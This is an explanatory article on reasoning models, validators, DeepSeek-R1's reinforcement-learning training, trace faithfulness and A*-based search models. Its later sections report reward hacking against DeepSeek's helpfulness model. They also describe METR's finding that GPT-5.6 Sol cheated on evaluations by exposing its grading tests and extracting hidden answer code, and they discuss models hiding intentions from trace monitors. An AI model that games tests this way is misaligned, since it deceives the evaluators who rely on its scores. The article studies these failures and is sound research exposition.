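# Large reasoning models and validator-guided search: robustness and interpretability

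## How reasoning models are built and what a validator does

A large reasoning model (LRM) is a language model trained further to write intermediate text before it gives an answer. The two best-known early examples are o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Researchers call the intermediate text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. It is an open question whether this text records how the model reached its answer, although both names suggest that it does.

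*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) points out that most of the documented progress of these models has come on tasks where something other than the model can check the result, such as a program that compares a number with an answer key, a compiler that runs tests, or a proof checker. A validator (many papers say "verifier") is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer or step. People hope validators will bring robustness, meaning right answers that hold up when the problems get harder or someone alters them. They also hope for interpretability, meaning that a reader can infer something true from the trace, but this need not improve when robustness does.

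### From predicting tokens to writing traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until a stop token comes up. Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps:

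$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Because each draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, which is why asking it many times can help. In the formula, each token also depends on all the tokens before it, so text before the answer can change the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting exploits this dependence. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few worked examples to the prompt, with each step written out, without changing the model. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that showed only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a new best result on GSM8K,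 a collection of grade-school word problems. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them.

Nye and colleagues had used an earlier form of the idea, called "scratchpads", which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations used mainly for questions about programs. By May 2022, another group had introduced the shorter method of telling the model to think step by step.

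Wei and colleagues ran two control experiments to test what the written steps do. In one, before answering, the model had to write a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary prompting, so extra tokens alone did not help, and the steps had to come before the answer. This is fair evidence that the answer depends on the written steps, but it does not establish that the answer depends on them in the way they describe.

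The move from prompting to training came with o1. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* suggests thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, with a single answer per problem, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which tries outputs, rewards some of them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded kind more probable. OpenAI published few details, but DeepSeek was more open about its training method, which centred on a reward that depends on whether the final answer is right.

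Training changes which texts are probable, but not how the model runs. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that R1 generates the tokens of its trace exactly as it does those of its answer, and that the marker between the two is just more text.

### Working longer and training further

Reasoning methods fall into two families, which are easy to confuse because most systems use both. One family spends more computation on each problem when it is posed: the system samples many answers, votes among them, checks them, or revises them. The other uses traces to change the model's parameters beforehand. The AIME scores for o1 show the difference. The same trained model scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it took the top answer from 1,000 ranked by a learned scoring function. Training produced the 74%, and the further 19 points came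 from extra computation on each problem, so comparing two models' scores is of little use without knowing which of the three procedures produced each score.

A long trace does not fit neatly into this division. OpenAI plots o1's accuracy against the computation it uses at answering time, and attributes the improvement to more time spent thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues find it strange to call this a new way of scaling, since every earlier language model also wrote longer outputs for some questions than for others, and R1 has no mechanism for adapting its effort to the problem. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice, because sampling answers and submitting only those that pass a reliable check can guarantee that they meet the checked criteria, which a single pass through a longer trace cannot do.

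The simplest way to use more computation is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which needs no checker. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per question, discarded the reasoning, and took the most frequent final answer. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but a much smaller model, UL2 with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method requires answers that a program can recognise as the same, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't count two different proofs of a theorem as votes for the same answer.

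Voting can succeed even when most samples are wrong, because with enough samples it settles on the answer the model gives most often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its samples are scattered over many different wrong answers, the right answer still wins. But if a single wrong answer accounts for 35% of the samples, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, stays near 43% accuracy, even though at least one sample is right for 98% of the problems. A validator could raise accuracy by picking out the right answers that voting misses.

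### Generators, validators and where they meet

The generator is the model that proposes candidates, and the validator checks them. A validator is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is wrong under the formal statement of the problem. A proof checker is the standard example, though it will accept a valid proof of a theorem that someone stated incorrectly. A learned validator is a model trained to score candidates, and it can accept wrong ones or reject correct ones. Unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code on sample inputs) are mechanical like a proof checker but not sound, because code can pass them and still fail on an untested input.

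Validators also differ in what they evaluate. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. A step score rates one intermediate step, and a model that has learned to give such scores is called a process reward model. Wang's tutorial describes reasoning as a sequence from a question $Q$ through steps $R_1, R_2, \dots$ to an answer $A$, where the score of each step may depend on the question and everything written so far. Step scores give more frequent feedback, but they require labels for individual steps. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field moved from human annotators, who are accurate but very expensive, towards labels that language models generate by trial and error.

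A validator can act at three points in the life of a system.

A validator can select training data. In rejection sampling, the generator writes many traces, the validator discards those that end in a wrong answer, and developers fine-tune a model on the rest. If the validator misses a wrong answer, that trace becomes a training example. One stage of R1's development used this method, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a total of about 800,000 samples for the resulting data and material unrelated to reasoning combined. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) suspect, but did not test, that weak generators with imperfect validators cannot produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model.

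A validator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the validator accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. Researchers call the result reward hacking. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks to avoid reward hacking.

Finally, the validator can act while the system is solving a problem. In the simplest version, it filters finished answers. It may also return an error message that goes into the next prompt, or score partial solutions so that the system extends the promising ones and drops the others. All of these are forms of validator-guided search, in which the system produces several candidates or partial solutions and uses the validator's verdicts to choose, extend, repair or discard them.

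Kambhampati and colleagues describe the two training uses as compiling the validator's signal into the generator. After training, R1 answers questions with no validator present, so even a model trained against a perfect checker can still give a wrong answer. The answer a user receives is guaranteed to be correct only if a validator checks it at solving time.

Training also requires that the generator already solve some problems within its allotted tries, whether the validator is used to select data or to provide reward. If every candidate fails, the validator has nothing to select.

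### The chance of at least one right answer

Suppose a generator answers a given problem correctly with probability $p$ on each try. The chance that $k$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.10$, ten samples give a 65% chance that at least one is right. With $p=0.01$, the chance is just under 10% for ten samples and 63% for a hundred. The corresponding benchmark figure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

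The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average success rate in it can greatly overestimate the result. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give a pass@10 of 96%. Iyengar computes 61% from the measured success rates on individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra samples rarely help on those 44 and are unnecessary on the easy ones.

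Pass@k measures how often a generator would succeed if a perfect validator chose from its k attempts, which can be far from what a user gets. A programming version of o1 entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under a limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when tests and a learned scorer picked the submissions, and OpenAI estimates it would have scored 156 if they had been picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's own grader did the selecting in that case, and few users have access to a comparable grader.

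### What an acceptance is worth

Most users have a validator that makes mistakes. Let it accept right answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$. Of all the samples, a fraction $pt$ is right and accepted, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Even a validator with low error rates can accept mostly wrong answers when few of the samples are right. With $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, a validator accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If it checks 10,000 samples and 10% are right ($p=0.10$), it accepts 950 of the 1,000 right answers and 450 of the 9,000 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted answers are right. If $p=0.01$, it accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers are right. The validator's error rates are the same in both cases,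 but the second has many more wrong answers for each right one. Acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by $t/f$, here 19, which raises odds of 1 to 99 to only 19 to 99.

It is tempting to think that more sampling will repair this, since more sampling does raise pass@k. But each new sample comes from the same mixture, and new acceptances arrive in the same proportion of right to wrong. Iyengar gives the exact result for a system that submits one accepted answer at random and counts as failing when it has none. Write $s=pt+(1-p)f$ for the chance that a sample passes. The submitted answer is right with probability

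$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The term in brackets increases toward 1 as $k$ grows. The fraction in front does not depend on $k$ and is the same share as before. The values for $p=0.01$ and $t=0.95$ are as follows.

| Samples | At least one is right | Submitted answer is right, f = 0.05 | Submitted answer is right, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
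| 100 | 63.4% | 16.1% | 61.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 16.1% | 99.2% |

The last column shows a sound validator. With $f=0$, the term for wrong acceptances vanishes, and every accepted answer is right, however small $p$ is. An imperfect $t$ then only makes the search take longer. The chance of success becomes $1-(1-pt)^k$, and if the validator wrongly rejects a right answer, another will usually follow. Stroebl and colleagues note one exception, a validator that rejects every right answer to some problem, and they do not know whether it arises in practice.

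Across a whole set of problems, an imperfect validator does worse than the single-problem formula suggests. The model solves easy problems within a few tries. The problems that remain are hard, with small $p$, so answers accepted late are the least trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They let models resample until a program passed the benchmark's own unit tests, then checked that program against a much larger hidden set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for computation.

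Real values of $f$ can be far above 0.05. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language models judging MATH-500 answers and found that they accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of only 1.8, so at $p=0.10$ an accepted answer would be right 17% of the time. Adding more judgments hardly helps on MATH-500, because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote over nine calls still accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, along with 95.5% of right ones. Extra calls helped more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the judges shared fewer mistakes. Nine calls cut wrong acceptances there by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy at 64 samples.

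The values of $t$ and $f$ also depend on the generator, not just the validator. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among HumanEval programs that pass the tests, a larger share is wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar found that, among wrong programs, a larger share passes when a stronger model wrote them, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two shares have different denominators and the results seem to conflict. Under the formula, they can both be true because a strong model's mistakes are plausible enough to pass more often, but its higher $p$ means there are fewer of them. An error rate measured with one generator may therefore not hold for another.

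When a validator gives scores, the system submits the top-scoring candidate, so its accuracy depends on how reliable the highest scores are. In Iyengar's data, selecting by one combined score gave the right answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. Selecting by the same kind of score gave the right answer on only about 43% of GPQA problems, lower than a single judge call achieved.

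### Readable, valid, faithful

Everything so far concerns answers. A validator that checks answers can raise accuracy by any amount without anyone reading a trace. Claims that traces make models "interpretable" conflate at least three properties.

A trace is readable if a person can follow it. This is a matter of style, and developers can train for it directly. The first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Users could not judge the readability of o1's raw traces because OpenAI hid them and showed model-written summaries instead.

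A trace is valid if every step is correct under the rules of the problem. Wei and colleagues checked this by hand for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K problems. Of 50 random chains that ended in the right answer, 48 were correct and the other two reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were nearly correct and the rest had serious errors. This is reassuring for short school problems in 2022, but it doesn't easily extend to longer traces. Kambhampati and colleagues complain that R1 produces over 30 pages even for small problems, and that few evaluations try to check them. They could check traces mechanically in small models that had learned to imitate search algorithms. A significant fraction of those traces had the right form but were invalid, and some of the invalid ones still ended in the right answer.

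A trace is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer, which is different from being valid. A model might have the answer to a well-known problem from its training data and then write out a correct derivation that played no part in producing it. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. A faithful trace can also be invalid, if it shows the mistake that led to a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. OpenAI's hope of monitoring o1 through its hidden trace also depends on the trace being "faithful and legible".

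A validator that reads steps can, in principle, test their validity, because the rules of the problem determine whether a step is correct. It cannot test faithfulness, which is whether the steps contributed to the answer, because the text of the trace could be the same either way. Experimenters have to intervene to test faithfulness, for instance by adding a hint to the question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

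## DeepSeek-R1, trained with an answer checker

DeepSeek trained R1 with a validator that compared final answers with an answer key or ran programs against tests. It did not assess the reasoning trace, which only had to appear between two tags. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* and in a 2025 *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which has a long supplement on what worked and what failed.

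### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave out their checking when they write up a solution.

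Each training step used 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 responses to each, 512 in all. A program gave every response two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the trace and the answer inside the right tags. In mathematics, the model had to write its answer in a fixed form, such as a box, so that the program could find and check it. For code, a compiler ran a set of test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward for correctness as 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

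DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 samples brought it to 86.7%. The responses grew steadily longer during training, although neither reward depended on length.

### How a group of answers becomes an update

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself. On an easy question nearly every response earns it, while on a hard one it is rare and worth learning from. The older standard algorithm, PPO, handles this by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares the responses to one question with each other. If a group of $G$ responses earns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

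$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight responses in a group are right and all eight use the tags correctly, so that the format reward is the same for each and cancels when the mean is subtracted. The mean correctness reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each right response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$.

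Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range in one update. The term $D_i$ penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

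A single number $A_i$ applies to the entire response. If one of the two correct responses contains a false step, training makes that step more probable along with the rest of the response.

The rarer right responses are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. When a share $p$ of the group is right, each right response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a single right response among eight gets +2.65. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then gives no signal about how to solve the problem, and only the penalty for drift remains. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, a question that the model solves once in 100 tries produces an all-wrong group 85% of the time, and a question it solves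 once in 1,000 tries does so 98% of the time.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and the model was weak at ordinary tasks such as following instructions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four further stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of traces in a conversational style. It then ran reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In the third stage, it collected the roughly 800,000 samples described earlier, including traces kept by rejection sampling, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. Finally, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning that combined the rule-based rewards with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives accuracy in percent after each stage.

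| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| 1. Fine-tuning on readable traces | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning with a language reward | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| 4. Second reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

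After the first stage, the model was 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of readable traces. The later stages made up that loss, but on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad the finished R1 still scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. In the third stage, the model reached 78.1% on AIME purely by imitating text. The checker had influenced that text, because it was used to select the traces and to train the model that wrote them.

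These scores could partly reflect contest problems in the training text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. R1 scored 75% on AIME 2025, which took place after training, so it kept most of its accuracy on similar new problems.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller open models by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. Distilled Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. A small model evidently gains more from a stronger model's traces than from its own reinforcement learning. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the same test, against 9.3% for GPT-4o.

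### Step scores and tree search

Scoring each step could in principle fix the problem of giving a whole response one score, since a false step would get a low score even in a response that reaches the right answer. DeepSeek tried step scores and abandoned them. It reports that general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, and that single steps are difficult to judge because models label them unreliably and people cannot label enough of them. It also considers reward hacking inevitable once a learned model scores the steps, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek did find step scores good for ranking finished answers and for guiding a search while the model solves a problem.

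DeepSeek also had little success with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and uses a learned value model to decide which ones to extend. DeepSeek used the search to find answers, trained the generator and the value model on the results, and repeated the cycle. Because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each partial solution, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guides every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it too hard to train one good enough for the generator to keep improving.

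DeepSeek gives no scores for either failed attempt, and it cautions that the failures do not show that the methods can't work. The failures explain why R1's training relied on answers alone, but they are weak evidence about step scores or search in general.

### The "aha moment" and the compiled verdict

An intermediate version of R1-Zero was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again by squaring both sides. DeepSeek uses "aha moment" to mean a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" during training. It claims the increase marks a distinct change in how the model reasons and clearly shows the model's "self-evolution".

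According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and reports that responses became much longer at that point, which leaves more room for any word. The habit may also have come from the base model's training text, which included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In response, DeepSeek points to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1. Reinforcement learning took it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that the gain in accuracy does not require leaked o1 traces, though it doesn't show where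 "wait" came from.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the interpretation altogether. A person says "aha" when something has suddenly changed in their mind. They argue that the model has no such internal state, and that after it writes "aha" its next computation differs only in having one more token in the input. This is a good reason not to take the word as a report of an insight, but the word could still be useful because every token affects the ones that follow.

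Their own account builds on "generate and test", an old scheme in which one component proposes solutions and another checks them. In their view, training compiles the checker's verdicts into the generator, until the model tends to propose what the checker would have accepted. On this view, a sentence such as "let me verify this" in a trace is just more generated text.

R1's scores on AIME 2024 suggest that training did not fully transfer the checker's ability to the model. R1 averages 79.8% with one sample and gets 86.7% by majority vote, while at least one of 64 samples is right for 90.0% of the problems. If the transfer were complete, R1 would not need 64 samples and an outside judge to reach 90.0%.

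The compiled verdicts concern only answers, so they leave open what happens to the trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the model's predicted answer depends on the trace by cutting the trace short at successive points. It also checks whether a second model reading the trace can tell which answer it supports. The paper concludes that rewarding answers is not enough to ensure either property, and it tests extra rewards aimed at both.

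### New abilities or more frequent ones

DeepSeek credits R1-Zero with developing new strategies. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% cannot establish this, because accuracy goes up whether a model learns to solve new problems or just becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two using pass@k with large k. They argue that if the base model solves a problem at least once in a few hundred tries, the ability was there before training.

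One study compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9% higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. As training went on, the share of problems solved on a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell, so the models solved fewer problems overall but solved them more reliably.

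A bad derivation can reach the right AIME answer by luck, because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read traces by hand for problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but lucky guesses do not seem to help the base model more than the trained one.

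Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve if training continues for long enough. Length could well matter, since one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But Yue and colleagues also found that coverage shrinks during training, which counts against running the same procedure for longer. So the disagreement depends on whether long training also changes something else, such as which problems the model has a chance to solve.

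*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this point. It accepts large-k pass@k as the right measure and attributes the limitation to groups in which every sample is wrong. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, no sample succeeds, so there is nothing to reinforce. The paper concludes that training needs outside structure and proposes a curriculum, a deliberate choice of which problems the model sees and when. This diagnosis follows directly from the GRPO formula, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training must stall. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning from problems it can solve may improve its chances on those it can't.

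In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) looked at where in a response the gain from RL arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the responses, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77 to 109%). Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain with no other substitutions.

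They also tested the idea that training only makes already likely responses more likely. A sampling method that sharpens the base model's distribution in this way added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. This may be partly because the method works poorly on long responses, more of which ended without an answer. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules also failed to reproduce the benefit of the borrowed tokens, which is further reason to doubt that R1-Zero's gains came from the word itself.

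On this evidence, a 4-billion-parameter base model can already carry out most of the steps but must still learn to make a small number of choices about what to do next. Whether learning those choices counts as a new ability is largely a matter of definition. The loss of variety matters in practice if a validator will check the model's answers. At 16 samples, the trained model still solved more problems than the base model, 40% against 30%. At 256 samples, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The mixture is a diagnostic tool and takes a lot of compute to run, but its result suggests that training for single-answer accuracy loses some correct answers that a validator could have found.

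This evidence does not settle the question for R1-Zero itself, because R1-Zero is far larger than these models and DeepSeek reported its 90.0% at 64 samples without a comparable figure for V3-Base.

### When the checker is wrong

Training can teach a model to exploit a checker's mistakes even if the model has no information about the checker. Suppose that all eight responses in a group are wrong but the checker accepts one by mistake. That response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, as if it had been correct. On hard problems, most of the reward can come from such mistakes. In the earlier example of a model that is right 1% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers were wrong.

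Random scoring mistakes mostly add noise, because nothing in a response predicts them. A systematic flaw is worse, because training can reinforce it. If a scorer favours long answers, they score higher in group after group, and each update makes them more common. Eventually every response in a group may benefit from the flaw equally. The advantages are then zero, and the reward does nothing to reverse the change.

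DeepSeek measured a case of reward hacking with its helpfulness model, which had learned from 66,000 pairs of responses compared by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses to prevent length bias. Over several hundred training steps, the helpfulness score still rose while the model being trained solved a smaller share of Codeforces programming-contest problems. DeepSeek measured the loss in programming, so the result does not directly show whether the responses also became less helpful to people. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

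Flawed checkers also cause trouble in evaluation. In June, METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

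METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval is wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. The model and its submissions are the same in all three calculations, and METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

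METR did not trace the cheating to the rewards used in training, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR had access to the model's raw traces and credits OpenAI for not training against them. A validator that punished suspicious traces would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions, which would make the traces less useful for catching the next exploit.

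## Maze solvers trained on records of a search

R1's traces run to many pages of ordinary language, and no fixed rules determine which steps are correct. By contrast, each line in a search algorithm's record has one meaning, and a program can check it. Since 2024, several groups have trained small models to write such records before they answer. To test whether the content of a trace matters, researchers can train one model on correct records and another on wrong ones.

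### How A* searches a grid

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm from 1968 for finding a shortest path. It keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. Each cell $n$ has a priority

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ estimates the number of steps left. On a grid without diagonal moves, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, which counts the columns and rows between the cell and the goal and ignores the walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest $f$, moves it to the closed list, and puts its free neighbours on the open list. When it closes the goal, it traces the path back to the start. The path is a shortest one because the Manhattan distance never overestimates the steps left.

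A step towards the goal raises $g$ by one and lowers $h$ by one, so $f$ stays the same. A step away from the goal raises both, so $f$ goes up by two. A* therefore tries the direct routes first and turns to detours when walls block them.

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) turns runs of A\* into text for a model to learn from. Its example is a 3×3 maze with the start at column 0, row 2 and the goal at column 1, row 0. Each line of the trace gives an operation, the two coordinates of a cell, and then $g$ and $h$, each marked with a "c" for cost.

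| Line of the trace | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Puts the start on the open list |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Adds its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Adds one new neighbour |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Adds the other |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Explores one of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Adds the goal |
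| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Closes the goal and stops |

The plan follows the trace and lists the cells on the path: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0). Every cell here has $f=3$, so A* had to break ties. It could also have gone through (1,1), producing a different trace and a different plan of the same length.

### Teaching a model to search in its own text

Lehnert and colleagues trained models from scratch on such sequences. Some learned to write the trace and then the plan, and others learned to write only the plan. The models that wrote traces did better, especially when training examples were scarce or the mazes were large, and they needed about a tenth as much training data. When A* broke ties in a fixed way, so that each maze had exactly one correct trace, these models reproduced sequences of thousands of tokens without error on more than 90% of test mazes.

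The group then moved to Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. A 45-million-parameter model found an optimal plan for 86.8% of test puzzles when it wrote only plans and for 90.8% when it wrote traces first. To shorten the traces, the group had the model write 32 responses to each training puzzle, kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on the results. After three rounds, the model, named Searchformer, reached 93.7%. Its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of the A* program it had learned from.

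Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer discovered a more efficient way to search. Kambhampati and colleagues object that A* is already provably optimal. That guarantee covers only searches that use the same estimate $h$, so a model could beat A* by learning a better estimate. It could also have broken ties more favorably or left out steps. The filter checked the plan and the length of the response, but these checks cannot distinguish the three cases.

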